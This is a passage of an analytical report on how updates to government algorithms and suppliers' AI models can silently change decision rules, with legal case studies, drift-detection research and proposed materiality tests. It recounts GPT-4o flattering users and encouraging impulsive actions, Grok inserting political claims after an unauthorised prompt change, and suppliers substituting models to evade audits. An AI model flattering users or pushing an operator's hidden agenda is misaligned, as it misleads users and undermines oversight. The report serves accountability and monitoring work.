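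Recipients found out when their hours changed. Those who sued alleged an average cut of 43%, according to *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Justia's summary of the state supreme court's 2017 decision. That would reduce 40 hours a week to about 23. The figure doesn't measure the average effect on everyone in the programme, because people whose hours stayed the same or rose had no reason to sue.

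In its 2017 decision, the state supreme court upheld a lower court's temporary ban on reducing the plaintiffs' hours while the case continued. It agreed that the plaintiffs had shown they were likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm without the ban. It also ruled that they didn't have to complete the department's own appeals process before going to court.

In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, decided the case, ruling that the department had not given the public adequate notice of the switch. He barred it from using the algorithm until it had adopted the rule properly. The department quickly issued an emergency rule to bring the algorithm back, and Griffen blocked that too.

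Unlike ICE, the department had gone through a form of rulemaking. But a notice gives people little warning if they can't tell from it that an algorithm will replace a nurse's decision. An agency that announced only "periodic model maintenance" before a retraining would give claimants similarly little warning.

### Benefit rules in Colorado

In 2004 Colorado introduced a computer system to decide who qualified for Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits. Programmers had to translate the stated policy, a large body of federal and state rules, into code. Danielle Citron, a law professor, reported in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that the programmers entered more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in federal or state law. Another made caseworkers ask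 food stamp applicants whether they were beggars.

Citron argued that the programmers had in effect made new policy, without the authority to do so and perhaps without realising it. The Colorado case resembles a retraining more closely than the immigration case does, in that there was no email like ICE's and no official wanted cancer patients to lose their coverage. In the year the system started, claimants began to sue over its errors and delays.

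The errors were easy to establish, though, once somebody looked. A reviewer could read the income limit in the code and see that it wasn't in the regulations. This check doesn't work for a learned rule when the policy is as vague as "likely to be erroneous".

### A blocked line of reasoning in disability claims

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to Americans whose disabilities prevent them from working. The examiners who make the first decision on a claim must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) explains that eCAT leads examiners through the five steps in the regulations and turns their answers into the agency's official explanation of the decision. If the claimant appeals, the judge reviews that explanation.

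When SSA introduced version 9.0 of the program, examiners could no longer use Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision, although the regulation that contains the rule stayed the same. SSA announced this in an administrative message, so the change was clearly deliberate. According to Talbert, SSA wanted to stop examiners from using the rule by accident. If they had been doing so, the update may have brought their decisions closer to the law. It may also have helped some claimants, because the rule covers people who can still do heavy work and generally points towards a refusal.

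Talbert is more worried about what a judge can see afterwards. If the software blocks a line of reasoning, the official explanation won't include it, so the judge can't tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the option of using it. The same problem would arise if a model stopped giving weight to a claimant's work history and the caseworker's file listed only the factors the new version used.

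This case is the weakest evidence of harm among the American ones. Talbert cites no court ruling on the update and no figures on how many decisions it changed. He considers the immigration case stronger because ICE removed an outcome altogether.

### The Dutch childcare benefit model

The Dutch tax authority pays part of parents' childcare costs. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to score applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect.

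In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator. It ruled that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later imposed a €2.75 million fine for this and other misuse of nationality data. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a self-learning "black box". Officials who received a high-risk application got no information about why the model had scored it that way, so they couldn't have noticed if the reasons had changed.

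The model was only part of a much larger scandal, which parents' lawyers, journalists and members of parliament helped to expose. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and often demanded that they repay a whole year's benefit over a small error. Those demands came from how officials and courts had interpreted the law, and the model had no part in that interpretation. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

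It is harder to say how far learning changed the criteria for checks. Nationality could become an indicator only because people supplied it as an input. Training could then determine how much it counted, alone or together with other facts about the family, and later training could change that weight. An investigator would have to run the same applications through successive versions of the model to find out whether this happened. The regulator was asking whether the tax authority could lawfully use nationality, and Amnesty was asking whether the system discriminated, so neither needed that comparison. The evidence therefore establishes that people made a discriminatory design choice in a learning system, but not whether training later changed the system's rule.

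### Are learned changes rare or just harder to find?

These cases are good evidence that an agency can use software to change who gets detained or how much care someone receives while the law stays the same. Hausman's study also shows that staff may go along with a new pattern of recommendations instead of correcting for it. Staff might do the same after a model is retrained, but the comparison is imperfect. ICE's officers knew from the email and the executive orders what their superiors wanted, whereas caseworkers using a retrained model might not know that anything had changed.

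None of the cases clearly shows a learned change of policy, possibly because there have been few opportunities for one. ICE's program was a points table, Colorado's system was a set of hand-written rules, and the Arkansas algorithm was fixed. Systems like these can't learn new rules from data, however often the agency uses them. If most government software is like this, learned changes should be rare.

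But investigators also relied on evidence that retraining may not leave. ICE's email stated the purpose of its update, and SSA described its change in a message to staff. Colorado's code contradicted public regulations. People in Arkansas could compare their new hours with their old ones. The retraining in the benefits example leaves no such message or contradiction, and a first-time claimant has no earlier result for comparison.

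The documented changes were also very large. The release rate in New York fell from 16% to under 2%, and NYCLU still had to sue to get the data. A retraining like the one in the benefits example wouldn't show up in the agency's monthly totals, so outsiders might see no reason to sue for more data.

The shortage of documented cases is weak evidence that learned changes are rare, because the usual methods of discovery would miss many of them. It isn't evidence that they are common either. Experiments, mostly on research datasets, have found that retraining changes some individual results even when accuracy hardly changes. Measuring how often this happens in government, and how often the changes fall on a particular group, would require agencies to keep their old models and publish comparisons with the new ones.

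## What happens when an outside supplier updates the model?

An agency that runs its own model can store the old version and compare it with the new one. If it uses another company's language model, it usually can't, because the supplier runs the model on its own computers. The agency's software sends text to an endpoint, a fixed internet address, and gets text back. The supplier can change what runs at that address without any change to the agency's code.

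Suppose the benefits agency asks irregular earners to explain in a letter why their pay varies. A supplier's language model labels each letter "explained" or "unexplained", and unexplained claims go to review. Several kinds of update could then change who faces a review:

- A new model version may be stricter about what counts as an explanation.
- If the agency uses a ready-made assistant, the supplier may edit its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. An instruction to keep answers short might make the model skip its reasoning and label more letters wrongly.
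- A new safety filter may block letters that mention violence. If the agency's code treats a missing answer as "unexplained", a claimant who lost work after leaving a violent partner will face a review.
- The supplier may change its serving setup, the hardware and software that run the model, or switch to a compressed copy that is cheaper to run.

The supplier's engineers may never have heard of the agency's review policy, and the agency may not know that they changed anything.

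### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used the default system prompt and a low temperature, which makes answers less random. Some of GPT-4's results changed greatly between the two versions.

| GPT-4's task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
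|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answers an opinion-survey question | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Writes code that passes its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Writes code that passes after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Answers a US medical exam question correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The June version had become better at programming, but it put formatting marks around its code. A customer whose software ran the code automatically would have seen most of it fail.

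On the medical exam, accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points, but 12.2% of the answers changed. Up to 8.2% of answers may therefore have gone from right to wrong, and up to 4% from wrong to right.

Some changes of this kind are due to chance. GPT-3.5 gave a different opinion on 27% of the survey questions in June than in March. But when Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice, the answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. At those rates, an agency that tests a language model on 500 reference letters would find 14 to 35 differences between two runs of an unchanged version. It should run each version at least twice and compare how often results differ between versions with how often they differ between runs of the same version.

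In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the common reading of the study as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. The study's first edition had tested only prime numbers, so they tried 500 composite numbers with no small factors. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither could really tell the two apart. When Chen and colleagues later added composites to their test, the March version still scored 84%, possibly because most composites have a small factor such as 2 or 3.

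Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed and that the study had no evidence of lost ability. They seem to be right, but a change in behaviour is enough to change an effective decision rule. If the model now labels a claimant's letter "unexplained", it doesn't help the claimant that a different prompt would have produced the old label. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about developers, whose products can break whether or not the model has lost any ability.

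The study compared two versions that OpenAI had named and dated, so it isn't evidence of secret changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) wrongly describes the fall in working code as happening "without any version change".

### Detecting a change behind a fixed address

Later researchers looked for changes that suppliers had not labelled. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used the probabilities behind a model's answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour and asked for one token in reply. They then compared two periods using

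S = (1/m) × Σ |a₁ᵢ − a₂ᵢ|

Here m is the number of different tokens observed, and a₁ᵢ and a₂ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods. These averages fluctuate even if nobody changes the model, so the test shuffles the replies between the two periods many times and counts how often the shuffled data give an S at least as large as the S from the real data. If that rarely happens, something has probably changed.

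In laboratory tests on 290 altered copies of five small models, this method could detect fine-tuning that consisted of a single adjustment of the weights, based on one example conversation. It was worse at detecting a popular kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Chauvin and colleagues estimated that checking one endpoint hourly would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

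They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from 10 companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if S was far above its usual level and greater than 1, which means that a typical token's probability had changed by a factor of about 2.7, so small updates would not have counted. They found no changes in 19 OpenAI endpoints. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and offer as a service. No company confirmed a change. Two did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes, and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

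In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a test that detects changes to a model from its answers alone. They developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log probabilities. At a temperature of zero, a model normally begins its answer to a given input with the same token every time. For a few inputs, though, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model may start with either. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie.

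Suppose an input produces "yes" and "no" equally often. Three answers from an unchanged model will all be the same by chance a quarter of the time. With five such inputs, the chance that this happens for all of them is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. The researchers used five inputs with three answers each, and found that a model changed by a single step of fine-tuning looked more suspicious than an unchanged one in about 87% of comparisons.

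They ran the test every day for 23 days on 53 commercial endpoints and found lasting changes in 8. One matches an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model. A customer who hadn't read the changelog could have thought they were still using the old one.

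A supplier might also send only some requests to a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers suppliers that substitute a smaller or altered model, intentionally or not, and argues that an audit should work even if the supplier tries to evade it. If a supplier sent 5% of the agency's 2,000 letters to a cheaper model, a daily test of a few answers could easily miss the substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this situation that uses ordinary answers. But the auditor has to run a copy of the advertised model for comparison, so an outsider can't use the test on a model whose weights are secret.

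None of these tests can identify which claimants an update affects, or distinguish new weights from a change of hardware. An agency could use a cheap daily test as an alarm and run its reference letters whenever it detects a change. *You've Changed* (2025) suggests another alarm, a statistical comparison of simple features of the answers, such as their length and their share of long words.

Suppliers can also make testing harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token test on OpenRouter but not on OpenAI's own service. Cryptographic proofs could show which model gave an answer, but only if the supplier cooperates.

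### Three incidents in 2025, and another in 2026

Companies have published accounts of several updates and faults that changed how their models behaved. Often, people at the company had intended part of the change, but not the part that caused the trouble.

| Incident | Did the company choose the change? | Did it announce the change at the time? | Did it explain afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | It chose the update, but not the flattery | No | Yes, in detail, about a week later |
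| Grok, May 2025 | Someone chose it without authorisation | No | Partly, within about two days |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | No | No | Yes, in detail, six weeks after the first fault began |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | It chose two changes and made one by mistake | It explained one to users | Yes, in detail |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, released on April 24 and 25, 2025. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI edited the system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about a day.

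The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Its automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. It released the update because the trial users seemed to like it. As in the benefits agency's retraining, someone approved the update without approving its most important effect. OpenAI expected the difference to be subtle, so it did not announce the update. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates, and to treat problems with behaviour as a reason to block a release.

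Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In May 2025 it began to answer unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, bypassing its review process. The new text was an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised tighter review and round-the-clock monitoring, but did not name the person or publish the exact change. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February.

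This case resembles the earlier example of a manager who secretly raises irregular earners' scores. Users noticed the change to Grok within hours because its answers were so far off topic. An instruction to be a little more sceptical of letters from seasonal workers could have gone unnoticed for months.

The faults in Anthropic's Claude models were accidents. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that the first affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, 2025, and became more common from August 29. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company traced it to a routing error, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour on August 31. A misconfigured group of servers corrupted some answers. A fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the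 chips, interfered with how Claude chose its next word.

Nobody had decided to release a new model, and customers still used the same version name. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed copy of Anthropic's account, adds that the company's standard evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's cloud service. Two agencies that used the same version through different cloud companies could therefore have had very different error rates.

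A similar episode in 2026 affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the product, none of which affected the service that other companies build on. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to speed up answers. On March 26 it released a change with a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, which made the model seem forgetful. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model worse at coding. The company had undone or fixed all three changes by April 20.

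Anthropic had explained the lower reasoning setting to users in a message inside the product, so they could object to a specific decision. Their feedback led the company to reverse it on April 7. The company took more than a week to find the caching bug after users began to notice its effects.

### Fixed versions and their limits

Many suppliers offer pinned versions, identifiers that are supposed to refer to the same model for as long as it is available. They may also offer a general name that they can redirect to a newer version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 under such a name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An agency that wants a stable rule should therefore avoid general names.

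But pinning a model doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Anthropic's documentation says it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) quotes this promise, then reports a change under a fixed Claude identifier. One component of the bias it was measuring halved, while another did not change. The model had reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but did so in every run when the researchers later tried to recreate those conditions. The paper summarises the problem as "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because customers have no setting that fixes how the supplier runs the model.

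*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to evaluate an AI agent that adapts to feedback. A measure of the evaluator's influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. The difference is much too large to be chance, but a change in the serving setup or an unnoticed fault in the experiment might also have caused it.

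*Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one customers receive. An agency might publish a careful fairness assessment in January and have no way of knowing whether it still applies in June.

Suppliers also retire old versions. In July 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months and expected developers to update regularly. The 2026 experiment used a GPT-4o version from August 2024, so at least some versions now last longer. But when a version is retired, the agency has to adopt a new model even if it hasn't finished testing, and in the EU it may have to ask whether the change counts as a substantial modification. If a claimant then appeals against an old decision, the agency can no longer run the letter through the model that labelled it. An agency that downloads an open-weight model can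 avoid this problem, but it has to run and secure the model itself.

### Why publishing the text isn't enough

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, the instructions it gives the model, after the May 2025 incident. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a news report from that month, found that xAI and Anthropic were among the few large AI companies that did so. Publishing prompts would help expose a secret political instruction, if the published prompt is the one in use.

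A public notice that quotes a new instruction is much less useful for predicting the effects of an ordinary edit. The instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026 limited the text between the model's actions to 25 words, and most final answers to 100. It was easy to understand, but Anthropic tested it for several weeks without noticing a problem, and only a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Programmers who read the exact instruction in a notice would not have been warned about worse code.

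OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are longer documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave, which makes them stated policies in this report's terms. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, so someone who monitored only the document would have seen no change. OpenAI acknowledged in its account that stating goals isn't enough without strong tests of whether the model meets them.

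A lawyer can work out many of a revised regulation's effects by reading it, because it has legal force. A new sentence in a prompt or behaviour document only influences the model, and someone has to measure how much. So a useful notice to the benefits agency would include results, for example that 60 of 500 reference letters received a different label and that 45 of these changed from "explained" to "unexplained". The supplier can't write that notice alone, because it doesn't have the letters or know what the agency does with the labels. The agency has to run the test itself, which it can do only if both versions of the model are available at the same time.

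### What an agency can put in the contract

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that customers test a supplier's update before adopting it, as they would any other change to software they depend on. For this to work, the contract would have to require the supplier to give notice of changes to the model, prompts, filters and serving setup, not just of new version names. The contract would also have to require the supplier to let the agency try the new version while the old one is still running, and to keep the old version long enough for the agency to switch back or deal with appeals.

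US agencies may find such terms hard to get. *FAR from the APA*, a 2026 post by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, argues that federal purchasing rules conflict with agencies' duty to explain their decisions. Its main example is SweetREX, a tool powered mainly by Google's Gemini model, which the Trump administration used to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations. Staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with the tool's recommendations. An update to Gemini halfway through such a review could have changed the standard for the remaining sections.

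Agencies buy most AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. Agencies must use Part 12 for commercial products wherever they can. It treats the government much like any other customer and limits its power to demand terms that aren't customary in the market. Goodwin and Salem argue that agencies therefore can't compel a supplier to disclose training data or audit logs. Guidance from the White House budget office binds suppliers only if an agency manages to write it into a contract. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a clause that would bind suppliers directly, but the technology industry objected that it was vague and threatened intellectual property. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to use Part 15 instead, a slower procedure that lets them negotiate individual terms.

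That argument is about how suppliers train and audit models, so it applies only partly to updates. Suppliers already sell pinned versions and publish release notes, and an agency could reasonably call these customary even under Part 12. It would have a weaker case for calling it customary to keep a retired model available for several years of appeals, or to give advance notice of every change to a filter or server. A supplier may agree to such terms voluntarily. Part 15 would let the agency negotiate for them, but suppliers wouldn't have to accept them, and a company with millions of other customers may not want to keep an old model running for one benefits office.

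## When should a model update count as a change of rule?

Suppose the benefits agency knows, before it installs version 2 of its model, that the update will change the outcome of 1,200 claims a month. An engineer can approve the update if it counts as maintenance, but if it counts as a change of rule, the agency may owe the public a notice, an explanation and perhaps a chance to comment. The Administrative Procedure Act has no provision about software updates, so American lawyers have been arguing about how to extend it to them.

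### When software makes policy

Citron, the law professor who documented the Colorado errors, argued in 2008 that programmers can make rules without intending to. American law has separate procedures for making rules and for deciding individual cases, but an automated system does both at once. A programmer who translates a regulation into code may change its substance, and the software then applies the changed version to everybody, though the public never had a chance to comment on it. A claimant who gets a wrong decision can't easily tell whether the system used a wrong fact or a distorted rule.

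Colorado had a correct rule to go back to. But a retrained model may apply a lawful reading of "likely to be erroneous", so Citron's argument covers it only if choosing between lawful readings can also be rulemaking. The court in *Hoctor* thought it could, at least when the agency set a minimum fence height of eight feet.

Courts might not apply this reasoning to algorithms consistently. Engstrom and Ho find that judges look at whether a policy binds the agency's staff, how far it alters people's rights and interests, and how much it adds to existing law, but that the results are hard to predict. In *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used a model to predict a company's levels of hazardous waste, and called it "one of many tools". The court agreed that the model left the agency some discretion, but still held that it was a legislative rule and needed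 notice and comment. Yet in 2007 the same court held that a set of agreements that left EPA no discretion was not a legislative rule. In those agreements, EPA had promised not to bring enforcement cases against livestock farms until it had worked out how to measure their emissions.

The public may also learn very little about a model from notice and comment. In 2006 the Social Security Administration (SSA) adopted rules to fast-track disability claims that are very likely to succeed. The published text mentioned a predictive model that would use factors such as medical history, treatment and clinical findings to identify claims with a high probability of disability. Engstrom and Ho report that it gave no more detail. Almost any later version of the model would fit that description, so SSA could retrain it for years without contradicting the rule.

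### What can a court check?

Some scholars think existing law can accommodate machine learning. *Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, summarises Cary Coglianese and David Lehr's argument for this view. An agency can explain why it adopted a model, how it designed and trained the model, and how accurate the model was in tests. Judges usually defer to agencies on highly technical questions, and the law has never required judges to examine an official's private thoughts. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, is more cautious. According to the Harvard note, she accepts that these models create particular difficulties for rulemaking, but suggests that describing a model's components, training data and test results could overcome them.

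*Machine Rulemaking* accepts that an agency could often satisfy a court this way, but doubts that the court would learn enough. In *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), a judge reviewed a conventional model of the declining beluga whale population in Cook Inlet. One variable was the number of belugas that killer whales eat, so the judge could consider whether the agency's assumption about that number was reasonable. A learned model may have no variable that corresponds to an assumption about the world, so a judge might instead have to decide whether the engineers chose a suitable optimisation algorithm.

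Sensible design doesn't guarantee sensible results either. Amazon spent four years on a model to pick out promising job applicants. It learned from past résumés, which came mostly from men, and began to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". The engineers removed the biases they found but couldn't be sure the model wouldn't develop others, and Amazon abandoned it.

Retraining further weakens review before deployment. Engstrom and Ho describe a model that the Securities and Exchange Commission trains on past referrals to its enforcement staff. The collection of referrals keeps growing, so the version people comment on may differ substantively from the one the agency later uses. A prediction that someone wants to challenge may also disappear in the next update. Engstrom (2024) calls this the "snapshot" problem in *The Automated State*. There is also a "bookend" problem, in which oversight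 tends to come before deployment or after harm, while designers make many of the important decisions in between.

People who wait until after deployment face other obstacles. In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a company could not immediately challenge an agency's decision to start a case against it, even though defending itself would be a burden. By the same logic, an irregular earner whom version 2 sends to review would probably have to wait for the result before challenging the selection. There would be no decision to reverse if the caseworker found nothing wrong, and if the caseworker did find an error, a court could call the way the agency selected the claim harmless.

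The Arkansas home-care case suggests that courts can more easily check whether a state gave proper notice of an algorithm than judge the algorithm itself. The recipients' lawyer obtained the algorithm as a 21-page printout that was extremely hard to scrutinise. The judge never had to decide whether it was a good algorithm, because he could see that the state had not given proper notice.

### A test based on effects

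Caputo proposes to make notice depend on what an update does. Under this proposal, an update is a material model change if it significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or the people affected. Four factors would guide the decision:

- **Outcomes.** The update may change the overall approval rate, or the distribution of results across protected groups. The agency would set limits in advance, and a change beyond a limit would presumptively require extra procedure.
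- **Reasoning.** The update may change which factors drive the outputs, as when the disability model switched from work history to medical evidence. Caputo suggests running a constant set of test cases through the network before and after retraining, and checking whether its internal activations have changed.
- **Populations.** The update may affect some people differently from others, for example by improving overall accuracy while making results worse for one demographic group.
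- **Architecture.** The agency may have replaced the type of model, which might deserve more scrutiny than fitting the old type to new data.

Some of these factors are more informative than others. Retraining nearly always changes a network's activations somewhat, so an agency would need to know how large a change matters. Editing the test cases would give it firmer evidence. A new architecture is a reason to check whether the results have changed, but it doesn't prove that they have. A different type of model might flag the same 2,000 claims as the old one, while an ordinary retraining might change the outcome for 1,200 people.

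After a material change, the agency would have to update its documentation of the system, give notice and explain the expected impact. More significant changes would carry heavier duties, and the agency would log smaller updates and the reasons for them. For version 2, the notice might read: "From June, we expect to review 40% of claims from people with irregular income, up from 25%, because last year's reviews found more errors in these claims." This is less work than notice and comment, but it would still warn people, give them reasons and create a record. If an official signs the notice, the change could also be attributed to that official.

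Caputo compares the test to the "logical outgrowth" doctrine, under which a final rule that nobody could have predicted needs a new round of comments. Similarly, a claimant who knows how the agency used to decide may be unable to predict what a retrained model will do.

### A test based on what officials may consider

Talbert begins with a different problem, which is software that restricts how officials can reason. His test would apply when a system has three features together:

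- Officials must use it for decisions that affect benefits, liberty or other legally protected interests.
- Its design limits the lawful lines of reasoning open to them, across all cases.
- This design shapes the official record that courts review.

Talbert relies on the existing idea that a policy can bind in practice even if it isn't phrased as a command. An agency might object that the law lets it develop policy case by case. He replies that this freedom is most defensible when officials keep real discretion, but software fixes the constraint before anyone opens a file, and officials can't adjust it.

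An agency whose system met the test would disclose the main design features that structure decisions, but not the source code. It would also consider whether existing law requires notice and comment for later changes that substantially alter the available reasoning or significantly affect outcomes. Minor changes to screens, thresholds or workflow that did neither would not raise this question.

### Trying the tests on four updates

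Version 2 probably passes Caputo's threshold of materiality, because it clearly affects two populations differently. Irregular earners face more reviews and everyone else faces fewer. The agency could object that irregular earners aren't a protected or demographic group, but the factor refers to "different populations", and seasonal workers seem to be one. The update may also have changed the model's reasoning, if the model now gives more weight to irregular income. An agency that had set a limit only for the overall review rate would conclude that nothing had changed, because that rate stays at 20%.

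Version 2 is probably not a change of rule under Talbert's test. Caseworkers have to deal with the claims the software sends them, but they can consider the same evidence and arguments as before. The risk score may not appear in the decision a court would read. The large shift in outcomes isn't enough, because the test also requires the software to limit lawful reasoning.

Suppose the agency finds that its scores are a quarter too high, so that claims scored 0.30 contain errors only 24% of the time. In a routine recalibration, an engineer multiplies every score by 0.8 and lowers the threshold from 0.20 to 0.16. The same 2,000 claims go to review, and neither test requires the agency to do anything.

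If the engineer forgets to lower the threshold, only claims with an old score above 0.25 will go to review. If there are 1,700 of them, the review rate falls from 20% to 17%. The change still fails Talbert's test. It is material under Caputo's outcome factor if the agency's limit is two percentage points, but perhaps not if it is five.

The tests can also give conflicting results in the other direction. Suppose new case software makes caseworkers choose a reason from a menu when they close a review, and the menu leaves out "seasonal work explains the variation". Caseworkers still clear nearly all the same claimants by choosing another reason. But the software is mandatory, it removes a lawful explanation, and the menu choice goes into the official record.

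| Update | Caputo's test | Talbert's test |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining raises reviews of irregular earners from 25% to 40% | Probably a material change | Probably not a rule |
| Recalibration leaves the same claims under review | Not material | Not a rule |
| Recalibration reduces all reviews from 20% to 17% | Depends on the limit set in advance | Not a rule |
| New menu removes a lawful reason but hardly changes outcomes | Probably not material | Probably a rule |

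An agency could use both tests, because they catch different problems. But Talbert's test would miss most of the learned changes that matter, because retraining usually changes how a model weighs the facts without changing the caseworker's options. Caputo's test would detect such changes, provided the agency measures the right things.

### Is there a rule if nobody stated one?

The Act defines a rule as an agency statement, and an agency might argue that a set of weights isn't one. A similar argument about code written by programmers would be weak, because anyone who can read the code can find the income limit in it. The argument is stronger for a retrained model, which contains no such text.

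But someone at the agency approved the release of version 2, and that approval determined how the agency would treat future claims. A court can also infer a policy from an agency's conduct, as Judge Hellerstein did in the immigration case. If the agency had recorded what version 2 would do, as Caputo wants, that record would be a statement in the ordinary sense.

Current law discourages agencies from measuring and recording the effects of an update. An agency that does so gives its critics something to challenge, while one that measures nothing can say it never stated a rule. Engstrom notes that outside regulation can discourage agencies from adopting good internal rules, because those rules give people something to sue over. Some officials told Engstrom and Ho's researchers that they had deliberately tried out AI in areas where courts were unlikely to review it. A duty to document updates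 would therefore have to apply to every agency that uses a high-stakes system, because voluntary documentation would mainly expose the careful agencies to challenge.

### What if the tool only advises?

Engstrom suggests using the existing distinction between binding and non-binding policies to decide which software goes through notice and comment. Software that makes a decision, or whose output staff must follow, would go through it, but software that gives a score to an official who can freely disagree would not.

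Engstrom and Ho add that human review has to be more than a formality, so staff need enough time and independence to reject what the software recommends. The legal status of a tool would then depend partly on working conditions. If overworked caseworkers start to accept every flag, an advisory tool has in effect become binding, even though nobody has updated it.

In the benefits example, the software decides which claims go to review and advises a caseworker, who then decides whether to pay. The agency could truthfully say that people make all its payment decisions, even while 800 irregular earners a month faced a review that no person had chosen for them. A better test than whether a human makes the final decision is therefore whether anybody can, in practice, depart from the software at the step that the update changes.

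### Small updates that add up

If the agency sets its limits in advance, a series of updates can change the policy substantially while each one stays below them. Suppose the agency has to give notice whenever an update changes any group's review rate by more than five percentage points. Four updates raise the rate for irregular earners from 25% to 29%, 33%, 37% and then 40%. None of them exceeds the limit, so the agency ends up with version 2's policy without having to announce it. This could happen by accident, or because a manager divided one unpopular change into four.

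Ferrario and Hatherley's remedy for users was to compare each version with the one at deployment. For a legal duty to the public, the natural baseline is the last version the agency announced. In the example, the first update would stay within the limit, but the second would require notice, because 33% is eight points above 25%. The version announced in that notice would then become the new baseline. The logical outgrowth doctrine supports using the announced version, because a court compares the final rule with the proposal the public saw, not with the agency's previous internal draft.

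The agency has to compare the new version directly with the announced one and can't add up the results of earlier comparisons. If four updates each change the outcome of 3% of claims, the fourth version could differ from the announced one on anywhere from 0% to 12% of claims, depending on whether later updates reverse earlier ones. The agency therefore needs to keep the announced version in working order, or at least keep its outputs on a large set of reference cases. An agency that rents its model from a supplier may not be able to run the old version.

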